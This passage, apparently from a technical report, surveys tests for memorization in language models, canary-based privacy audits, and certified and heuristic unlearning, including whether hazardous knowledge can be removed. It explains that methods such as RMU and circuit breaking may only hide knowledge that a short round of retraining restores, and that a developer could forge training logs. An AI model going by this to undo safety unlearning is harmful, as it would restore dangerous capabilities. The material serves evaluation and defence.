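A completion is good evidence of memorization only if a similar model, trained without the passage and its near-copies, cannot produce it. Diwan and colleagues had no such control, so nobody knows how many of VaultGemma's matches a model like that would also produce. Whether a model memorized a dangerous passage or reconstructed it from other text hardly matters to the person who receives it, but it matters to the developer, because deleting exact copies won't help if the model can reconstruct the passage.

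### Text that seems forgotten and returns

A completion test measures what a model can reproduce at one moment. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages through the training of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models whose developers saved many intermediate versions. They chose passages that occurred only once and were hard to compress, which excludes simple patterns. They gave each version 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it produced into the original text.

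The number of edits rose and fell from one version to the next, with no clear trend. Some passages needed more than 50 edits after 10,000 training steps but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not processed them again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization.

To test whether the earlier version already held these passages, the researchers added a small random number to each of its weights, repeated this 200 times and kept the best output. This recovered passages that later returned in training, but not passages that the model had failed to memorize or had not yet processed. Taking 200 random outputs from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the hidden passages. But the model assigned them clearly higher probabilities than unmemorized text, so a tester can also detect them by checking probabilities.

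Near-copies may explain some of these cases. The paper's examples include a website disclaimer and an automated chat message, which are both likely to recur elsewhere with small changes. The researchers repeated their analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other text, but that filter would miss a copy with a change every 20 tokens.

Neither model's developers used differential privacy. VaultGemma's guarantee also limits this kind of recovery for a single sequence, because it covers any processing of the released weights, including adding noise. It gives no such assurance for a passage that appears dozens of times in the training data. Google's test examined only the model's output, so it could have missed latent memorization of repeated text.

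### Planting canaries

Testers can write their own test passages, called canaries, so that they know how many times each one appears in the training data and have unseen passages for comparison. They insert some of the canaries into the training data a chosen number of times and hold back the rest.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write canaries in the style of the private data (the Enron emails in their experiments). They increased the randomness of its output so the text would be unusual but, in most cases, still coherent. They inserted 3,000 canaries into the training data and held back 3,000 others. To measure recitation, they gave the trained model 50 tokens of each canary and asked for the next ten. They subtracted the number of successes on the held-back canaries to remove matches the model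 could get by guessing.

Since the canaries contain nothing private, a developer can insert each one several times to test how well the model protects a secret shared by a small group. For a secret like the Harrowmere temperature, the developer could invent another pottery and mention its firing temperature in five differently worded documents. A developer who plans to release only synthetic text can train a second model on that text and check that model for traces of the canaries. Mitchell and colleagues found this test more sensitive than an earlier method that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the synthetic text.

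In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used canaries to study repetition. They planted 800 different email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models with one to two billion weights each. They then gave each model the text before a planted value and checked whether the value appeared in its output.

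Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88% of the values that occurred ten times, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of those but 62% of the values that occurred 50 times. Values had to be repeated the most before VaultGemma revealed them, but it still revealed 46% of those that occurred 50 times. Its private pretraining doesn't protect data added in later training without differential privacy.

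With private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. This held even for values that occurred 50 times, where the chained group guarantee sets no useful limit. Ten random attempts per value also failed. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. Clipping delayed the leak in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model still revealed every value that occurred 50 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed more of those values with clipping (83%) than without it.

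Some of the private models had learned little. On a task with three possible answers, VaultGemma scored 64% with clipping alone and 32% after private training, no better than guessing. Gemma 2 2B gives better evidence because it still scored 74% after private training and revealed nothing. For each model, 240 of the attempts were for values with 50 copies. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

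### A lower limit on epsilon

Canaries can also test the privacy guarantee. A privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on epsilon from the training settings, while an audit finds a lower limit from the model's behaviour. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 canaries and inserted a random half of them into the training data. After training, they measured how well the model predicted each canary and made 100 guesses about which ones had been in the data.

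If delta is zero, a guess about a canary can be right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

A tester's expected accuracy is at most 73% for an epsilon of 1 and 98% for an epsilon of 4. With an epsilon of 1 or less, a tester would get 81 or more of 100 guesses right less than 5% of the time, so 81 correct guesses are good evidence that epsilon is above 1. Even 100 correct guesses establish only that epsilon is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence and a delta of 10⁻⁵. An audit of 100 guesses therefore can't show at that confidence that epsilon is as high as 4, however much the model leaks.

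The results depended heavily on the canaries. For models trained at an epsilon of 4, canaries that ended in a token found nowhere else in the data gave a lower limit on epsilon of about 1, while canaries with random endings gave a limit close to zero. The true epsilon of the finished model could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 4.

The audit found nothing when the model had processed each canary only about once. It also found less when each batch held a smaller share of the data. VaultGemma processed each sequence about four times, and each batch held about one in every 25,000 sequences in the data. The same audit would probably give a lower limit on epsilon near zero for VaultGemma, whatever the true value.

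Audits are more useful for catching mistakes. If an audit's lower limit on epsilon is above the developer's published value, the developer's code or calculation is almost certainly wrong. For a published epsilon of 4, an audit would need more than 100 guesses to produce a lower limit above 4.

### Telling training text from other text

These audits rely on membership inference, usually by checking whether the model predicts a text unusually well. Panda and colleagues cite work that found this method largely ineffective on ordinary text in large language models, partly because training usually goes through the data only once. Some reported successes came from comparing different kinds of text. For example, if all the training articles are older than the comparison articles, a test can separate the two groups by age alone. Randomly chosen canaries avoid this problem.

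A successful membership test shows that a text influenced the model, but the model may be unable to produce it. In Noor and colleagues' work, one method scored above 0.96 at distinguishing inserted canaries from held-back ones in several non-private models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method scored only 0.54 at predicting which inserted values a model would reveal. A simpler measure of how well the model predicted each value scored 0.69.

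Che and colleagues prove that a model can show clear signs of having trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. They also prove that a model can reproduce a text even when tests based on its predictions for that text find no sign that it trained on it. The second proof assumes a dishonest developer who controls the training run, so that result is a greater concern for an outside auditor than for a developer testing their own model.

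### Asking about facts

Completion and membership tests both start from a particular wording. To find out whether a model retains a fact in any wording, a tester has to ask about it. Hu and colleagues privately fine-tuned Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors, then asked the models which genre each author writes in and counted how often the answer was correct.

At an epsilon of 8, some versions of the model with seven billion weights answered more than 80% of these questions correctly, while others answered almost none correctly. Hu and colleagues call this spread empirical privacy variance. They kept only versions that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text, so the low scores did not come from failed training.

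Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate increased leakage, and the learning rate had the largest effect. For the same amount of computation, using larger batches and fewer steps reduced leakage. The settings developers usually choose to maximize accuracy at a given epsilon also tended to increase leakage.

The guarantee allows such a spread. With an epsilon of 8, a single record can multiply the chance of a right answer by almost 3,000, and the training data contained several paraphrases of each profile, which loosens the limit further. The stated epsilon may also be slightly off, because Hu and colleagues shuffled the data but used a calculation that assumes Poisson sampling. A regulator who found little leakage from one model at an epsilon of 8 couldn't safely approve other models on that basis, even at a stricter epsilon.

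A canary audit would not have identified the leaky models. Hu and colleagues applied the method of Panda and colleagues and compared the resulting lower limits on epsilon with how much the models revealed. The rank correlation was −0.13, where 0 means no relationship. They suggest the audit may partly measure how well a model predicts text in general.

Tests that ask the model questions also need a control, since a model that was never trained on a profile can sometimes guess the genre. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't remember the profile, since the model may answer correctly when the question is reworded or asked again.

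### Recitation tests and hazardous knowledge

VaultGemma recited no training text in Google's test, but it answers 11% of TriviaQA's questions correctly. Similarly, a model can fail to continue the potter's notebook and still give the Harrowmere temperature when asked.

A random sample of training text also contains little about any one dangerous subject. If one passage in 100,000 concerns the subject, a million sampled passages would include about ten on it. If the model recited none of the ten, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the recitation rate for the subject is below about 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer would need to test about 3,000 passages on the subject and find no matches.

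Documents that a filter has flagged could supply those passages. They make a useful test when the developer has left them in the training data, or wants to know whether near-copies got past the filter. But they will not resemble the documents the filter failed to recognise, which the model is most likely to have learned from. Even a perfect result on the flagged passages would cover only their wording. The developer would still have to ask the model questions to find out what it knows about the subject, and set it tasks to find out whether it could help with a real project.

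## Verifying that a model has unlearned something

A developer may discover after training that a dangerous document got past the filter, or that the model can answer questions it was not supposed to. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data, called the forget set. Most unlearning research responds to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand the deletion of their data. Unlearning guarantees therefore apply to records, and a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has to identify the records it came from.

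### Exact and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means deleting the forget set and retraining from scratch. The new model cannot know anything that only the forget set could have taught it, but training it takes about as much compute as training the old one. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SISA that needs less retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, saves copies during training, and combines the models' answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, starting from the last copy saved before the model processed it. Al Mahmud and colleagues consider SISA impractical for large language models because the developer has to store and run many models, each trained on only part of the data.

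Certified unlearning accepts a model that is statistically close to a retrained one. Following Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, let A be the training procedure, D the full data and F the forget set. An unlearning procedure U satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

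and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. R is a reference procedure that never receives the forget set. It can be plain retraining, or retraining followed by the unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. With the second choice, an unlearning procedure that ruins every model can still earn a certificate, because the two ruined models are alike. As Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out, the guarantee is that the models are hard to tell apart, not that either is useful.

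### Why a private model may need no change

This inequality has the same form as the definition of differential privacy. A privately trained model is already statistically close to one trained without any given record, so leaving it unchanged counts as certified unlearning of that record. If someone asked Google to remove one 1,024-token sequence from VaultGemma, Google could keep the same weights and correctly certify the result at an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

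Group privacy extends the certificate to larger forget sets, but the guarantee weakens as the set grows. Five sequences give an epsilon of 10, and a handbook that fills 30 sequences gives an epsilon of 60, which is too weak to be useful in practice. Koloskova and colleagues calculate how much noise DP-SGD would need to keep the certificate fixed as the forget set grows. In their formula, the variance of the noise grows at least with the square of the number of records, so preparing a model to forget 100 records requires noise with at least 100 times the standard deviation needed for one. The developer also has to decide before training how many records the model should be prepared to forget.

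Differential privacy is sufficient for certified unlearning but not necessary. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar one. This classifier is not private at all, but deleting a stored example removes it completely. An example can't be deleted this way from a neural network, because it affects many weights that also depend on other examples.

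### Certified removal in a simple model

Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Such a model has a single best set of weights for any dataset, which makes it possible to estimate how those weights would change if one record were removed.

An even simpler model shows the main step. Suppose the model is one number, w, its predicted firing temperature for every pottery, and training minimizes the sum of (w − y)²/2 over the recorded temperatures y. The four recorded temperatures are 1,090, 1,100, 1,110 and 1,184 degrees, so the best w is their average, 1,121. To remove the last record, the developer calculates its gradient at the current w, which is 1,121 − 1,184 = −63. The developer then divides this by the curvature of the loss on the other records, which measures how quickly the slope of that loss changes as w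 changes. Each record contributes 1, so the curvature is 3. Adding −63/3 = −21 to the old w gives 1,100, which is exactly the average of the three remaining records.

For a model with many weights, the same update is

w_new = w_old + H⁻¹ × Δ

where Δ is the removed record's contribution to the gradient and H is a table of curvatures for the remaining data. The update is exact when the loss is a sum of squares, as it is here. For other losses, such as the one for a yes-or-no classifier, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the update lands slightly off the best weights.

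A small error can still give the record away. If only the deleted record ever used a particular weight, retraining would leave that weight at zero, and any other value, however tiny, shows that the record was once there. Guo and colleagues hide the error with noise that they add before any deletion request arrives:

1. During training, add a random slope to the loss, which shifts the best weights by a random amount.
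2. When a request arrives, apply the update above.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the remaining error, measured as the length of the gradient that is left over.
4. Add this to the limits from earlier removals.
5. If the total exceeds a budget, retrain from scratch with a new random slope.

The budget for accumulated error is σε/c, where σ is the size of the noise and c depends on δ. With a δ of 1 in 10,000, c is about 4.4, so at an ε of 1 the error may reach 23% of σ. More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate.

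In one test, researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene from features that a separate network had extracted from a million images. Allowing for more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

Some records used up far more of the budget than others. In a test with handwritten digits, removing an oddly shaped 3 or 8 required a much larger update than removing a typical one, because the model had relied on that example to learn its unusual details. Removing a document that is the only source of a fact probably also requires a large update, and these are the documents a developer is most likely to want removed.

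The method doesn't work for a whole neural network, because the network's loss has many low points instead of one. Guo and colleagues suggest using it only on the last layer and training the layers below with differential privacy. In a test with photographs of house numbers, this gave 71.2% accuracy at an epsilon of about 0.1, while a network trained privately throughout reached 22.7%. The epsilon for the private layers is added to the epsilon for removal from the last layer, so the certificate for a deleted record can't be stronger than the private layers' guarantee.

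### How many deletions each approach allows

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), compared differential privacy with dedicated unlearning by asking how many records each can remove before the model gets noticeably worse. They call this number the deletion capacity and allow the expected loss on new data to be at most 0.01 above the best achievable. For n training records and d weights, ignoring constants and logarithms, the capacities are

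- differential privacy: n/d^(1/2)
- dedicated unlearning: n/d^(1/4)

With a million records and 10,000 weights, these come to 10,000 and 100,000 deletions. The difference comes from using the forget set. A private model has to hide the effect of any records that someone might later withdraw. A dedicated method receives the records to be removed, subtracts most of their effect with an update like the one above, and needs noise only to hide the small error left over. If it removes m records, that error scales with the square of m/n.

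Both results require a loss with a single minimum, so they may not hold for language models. The dedicated method also stores the table of curvatures, which has d² entries for a model with d parameters. For a model the size of VaultGemma, the table would have a billion billion entries.

Unlearning can require storing information beyond the trained model. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) proves that, in the setting it studies, no method that keeps only the trained model can beat differential privacy by more than a constant factor. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the model and the forget set, and shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion.

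For example, a model that stores only the highest firing temperature in its training data will store 1,184 degrees whether it was trained on 1,184 and 1,180 or on 1,184 and 1,040. Once 1,184 is removed, the right answer is 1,180 in the first case and 1,040 in the second, but nothing in the model shows which case applies. A developer who expects to unlearn documents later therefore has to keep the training data or some record of it, which may itself contain dangerous text.

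### Certificates for neural networks

In 2025, Koloskova and colleagues proposed a certificate that requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Their main method starts from the trained model and shrinks its weights if their overall length exceeds a limit. It then fine-tunes the model on the remaining data, clipping each update and adding noise, as DP-SGD does. The proof compares this run with a hypothetical run that starts from a model retrained without the forget set. Shrinking the weights limits the initial distance between the two models, and clipping limits how much further apart the updates can push them. After enough steps, the noise makes it hard to tell whether the final model came from the original or the retrained one. The developer can then fine-tune normally on the remaining data without weakening the certificate, because this step doesn't use the forget set.

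The noise in this method doesn't depend on the size of the forget set, because the limit on the starting points already covers every possible case. This is a major advantage over group privacy. The experiments used an epsilon of 1, a forget set of a random tenth of the training images, and two networks, one with 4,000 weights and the other with 20,000. The larger network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. It reached 50% after 23 passes, while retraining took 30.

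Another experiment used a small three-layer network on top of a frozen image model pretrained on public data. On a task with 100 kinds of image, the network reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A version trained with DP-SGD and certified through group privacy never exceeded 20%, even with an epsilon of 50.

Unlearning is harder to certify in larger networks, because the noise in every weight adds up. For the same noise per weight, the total noise vector is more than 200 times as long in a network with a billion weights as in one with 20,000. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of unlearning, describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual way to certify unlearning in neural networks. But when Dolgova and Stich tried it on a small image transformer, accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further steps of normal fine-tuning.

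They argue that part of the problem is the certificate itself, which holds for any starting point within the limit, including random weights. Suppose unlearning gives a good model after some number of steps in 95% of runs. At an epsilon of 1, the failure rate starting from random weights can be at most about 14%. The same procedure would therefore train a good model from scratch in the same number of steps, so it cannot be much faster than the best way of retraining. By this reasoning, some of the time that Koloskova and colleagues saved may have come from the training settings rather than from anything useful in the old model.

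Dolgova and Stich propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step. They also replace the worst-case distance between the two starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained model and a retrained one. These changes avoided most of the loss in accuracy on two standard image datasets. However, the guarantee then depends on the estimate and may not hold if the real distance is larger. Measuring that distance directly would require the retraining that the method is supposed to avoid.

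### Training privately first and fine-tuning later

*DP2Unlearning* takes a different route, designed for language models, and works in three stages:

1. Train a base model with differential privacy and keep a copy permanently.
2. Fine-tune it on the original data without privacy, to restore its accuracy, and release the result.
3. When a deletion request arrives, discard the released model, return to the base model and fine-tune it on everything except the forget set.

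Only the private stage processes the forget set, so the base model's guarantee also holds for the final model. For the first stage, Al Mahmud and colleagues used either DP-SGD or a cheaper method that randomly replaces informative words in the text with similar ones. They tested the framework on two existing models, Phi with 1.5 billion weights and Llama 2 with 7 billion. The data was 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 pairs.

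The table gives results for a forget set of 200 pairs and an epsilon of 1. Usefulness combines scores on the remaining pairs and on questions about the real world. The similarity score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer right answers about the forgotten authors. A value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models.

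| Method | Phi: usefulness | Phi: similarity | Llama 2: usefulness | Llama 2: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| DP2Unlearning with DP-SGD | 0.51 | 0.99 | too costly to run | too costly to run |
| DP2Unlearning with replaced words | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Training the model to reply that it doesn't know | 0.51 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

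DP2Unlearning was much closer to retraining than the last method, which left the original answers largely intact. But a high p-value only means that the test found no difference. For Llama 2, the p-value fell from nearly 1 with 40 forgotten pairs to 0.18 with 400, as one would expect if more questions made a small real difference easier to detect. Al Mahmud and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the test, and report other measures on which the models remained similar.

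Unlearning took about 17 minutes for Phi, compared with 33 for retraining. But preparation (the first two stages) took 91 minutes with DP-SGD, compared with 34 for ordinary training. At those rates, the developer saves time overall only from the fourth deletion request, or from the second with replaced words.

It is unclear how much the private stage contributed to the faster unlearning. On a measure of overlap with the right answers, Phi scored 0.45 before training on the authors, 0.42 after private training and 1.00 after ordinary training. The privately trained model had apparently learned almost nothing specific about them, and changing epsilon from 0.5 to 100 made little difference to the DP-SGD results. Unlearning used five passes through the remaining data and retraining used ten, so stopping earlier may explain most of the speedup.

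The certificate is also weaker than it looks, because the proof carries over the guarantee for only one record, a single question and answer. The smallest forget set had 40 records. By group privacy, an epsilon of 1 for each record becomes 40 for the set, which is no meaningful limit. The models performed well in the tests, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover an author with 20 records or the models' original training.

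The second stage is the main concern for hazardous knowledge. The released model has learned from the raw data without protection, so if the developer publishes its weights, anyone who downloads them keeps access to whatever a later version unlearns.

### Why the weights cannot prove it

A certificate describes the probabilities of outcomes over many possible training runs, but an outsider has only one set of weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that those weights cannot prove that the developer left a document out, because training with and without the document can produce the same weights.

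A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has two weights, and a batch contains the potter's notebook, with a gradient of (−0.6, 0.8), and another sentence, with a gradient of (0.8, −0.6). The average is (0.1, 0.1). Two unrelated sentences with gradients of (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have the same average. A developer who trained on the first batch could present a log that lists the second, and anyone who reran the logged training would get the published weights. An exact match is unlikely in a network with billions of weights, but a large dataset gives the developer many batches to search for a close match, and an auditor has to tolerate small numerical differences.

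Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the developer ran. The developer would have to commit to a fixed list of documents before training, not just write a log afterwards, and someone independent would have to confirm that the training used that list. Differential privacy raises the same difficulty, since nobody can determine VaultGemma's epsilon from its weights. Koloskova and colleagues treat forged unlearning as a separate problem from the one they address.

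Even honest retraining can reveal what the developer removed. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that this can happen when people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Suppose ten potters ask the first model for the Harrowmere temperature and withdraw their own records only if it answers correctly. The developer later deletes the notebook containing the temperature and retrains. If the new model also lacks the potters' records, an observer who knows their plan can infer that the first model answered correctly, even though the new model never processed the notebook. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records requires protecting the existing ones too.

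### What membership and relearning tests can show

An outsider without access to the procedure can only test the model. Membership inference might show that a document still influences the model, but a negative result is weak evidence that it doesn't. Wei and colleagues ran four membership tests on the larger Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. For texts planted only once in the training data, the best score was 0.58, little better than guessing. That model had not undergone any unlearning, so a similar score after unlearning would not confirm that the text's influence had been removed.

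Relearning tests check for knowledge that a model has but no longer shows. The tester trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the knowledge comes back. If the tester trains it on the forgotten facts, it proves little when they come back, because the model may have learned them again.

Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They divide the forgotten facts into two groups that give no clues about each other, train the model on one and test it on the other. For example, a tester could make a model unlearn the temperatures of ten unrelated potteries, reteach it five and ask for the rest. If the model answers correctly, that information must still have been in its weights. For facts from the original training, this procedure recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. Deeb and Roger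 also warn that unlearning methods may look more robust than they are when the forgotten facts come from recent fine-tuning, as the facts about invented authors in *DP2Unlearning* do.

The filtering studies, in which retraining quickly undid circuit breaking and RMU, also suggest that much unlearning only hides knowledge. Any model can learn a subject eventually, so a tester needs to compare how fast the unlearned model relearns it with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns it. If the unlearned model is much faster, it still holds traces of the knowledge. If it isn't, the result applies only to the training texts, settings and number of steps the tester tried. A valid certificate covers any choice of these. Huang and Canonne prove for their setting that later processing, which includes further training on unrelated text, cannot weaken an unlearning guarantee. The same is true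 of differential privacy.

### Unlearning tests on the Hubble models

Each Hubble model with planted texts has a counterpart trained on the same data without them, which allows a comparison that most tests lack. Wei and colleagues used the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens and chose passages from little-read books and invented biographies, each repeated 256 times. They randomly split each kind of text in half, aiming to make the model forget one half and keep the other, which differed only in content. A third group consisted of similar texts that neither model had trained on.

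The experiments covered RMU, representation rerouting (the technique behind circuit breaking) and a newer method called SatImp, each with many combinations of settings. For the books, the test was how well the model predicted the passages. For the biographies, the model received the text before a personal detail and had to choose the right continuation.

None of the three methods reached the goal, though SatImp came closest. Each made the model worse on the texts it was supposed to forget, but also on the half it was supposed to keep and on similar texts it had never processed. The researchers had used Wikipedia text to represent the knowledge worth preserving. When they used the half they wanted to keep instead, the overall pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did even worse.

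The methods seem to damage everything that resembles the forget set instead of removing particular texts. This fails someone who asks for the deletion of one biography. It may matter less to a developer who wants to remove a whole dangerous subject, since related documents may be dangerous too, but it could also remove harmless knowledge, such as ordinary ceramics along with the Harrowmere glaze. The texts were also an extreme case, because each appeared 256 times.

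### From forgotten documents to forgotten knowledge

All the guarantees above compare a model with one trained without the forget set. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that this is often the wrong comparison for generative models. Even without the removed documents, a model may be able to infer the same information from the remaining ones, or produce it when a user supplies the missing part. Preventing certain outputs and removing the influence of certain data are different goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

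Certified unlearning can even guarantee that a model retains a fact found elsewhere in its training data, because the inequality in the definition works in both directions. Suppose a developer unlearns the potter's notebook but leaves thousands of handbooks in the data, and a retrained model would give the right temperature in 90% of runs and fail in 10%. With an epsilon of 1, and ignoring delta, the unlearned model can fail in at most about 27% of runs, so it must give the right temperature in at least about 73%. A smaller epsilon, which means a stronger certificate, raises that minimum toward 90%.

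Koloskova and colleagues draw a similar distinction between removing particular training examples, which their certificate covers, and removing a topic, such as everything about Harry Potter, which other researchers attempt without formal guarantees.

One reply is that the developer in this example chose the wrong forget set. If the forget set includes the handbooks and everything else on the subject, the unlearned model is compared with one trained on filtered data, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a model can lack the knowledge in practice. A certificate would then extend this result to the unlearned model. If only 1% of the models trained on filtered data passed some test of dangerous ability, at most 2.7% (plus delta) of models unlearned at an epsilon of 1 would pass it. The certificate also covers tests that nobody has run, as long as the filtered models would fail them.

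Comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set works in principle, but choosing the documents for that set is difficult. It has to include texts that the developer's filter missed, since the comparison model will also learn from any that stay in the data. Differential privacy cannot certify the removal of so many records. Noisy fine-tuning can, but so far only in networks far smaller than a useful language model. Someone also has to test what the comparison model can do. If the developer trains it at full size, unlearning is unnecessary because the developer can use that model instead. A smaller comparison model costs less but could be misleading, since larger models may infer more from the same remaining text.

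Another reply is that a developer who wants to prevent harm doesn't need to imitate a retrained model and can target the dangerous ability directly, whichever documents taught it. RMU, output filters and training to refuse all do this, and they can prevent answers that a model trained without the forget set would still give. This is a reasonable choice for a company that keeps its weights private and can monitor use of the model. But the only evidence that these methods work comes from tests, and the relearning results suggest that once the weights are public, a short round of further training can restore much of the knowledge.
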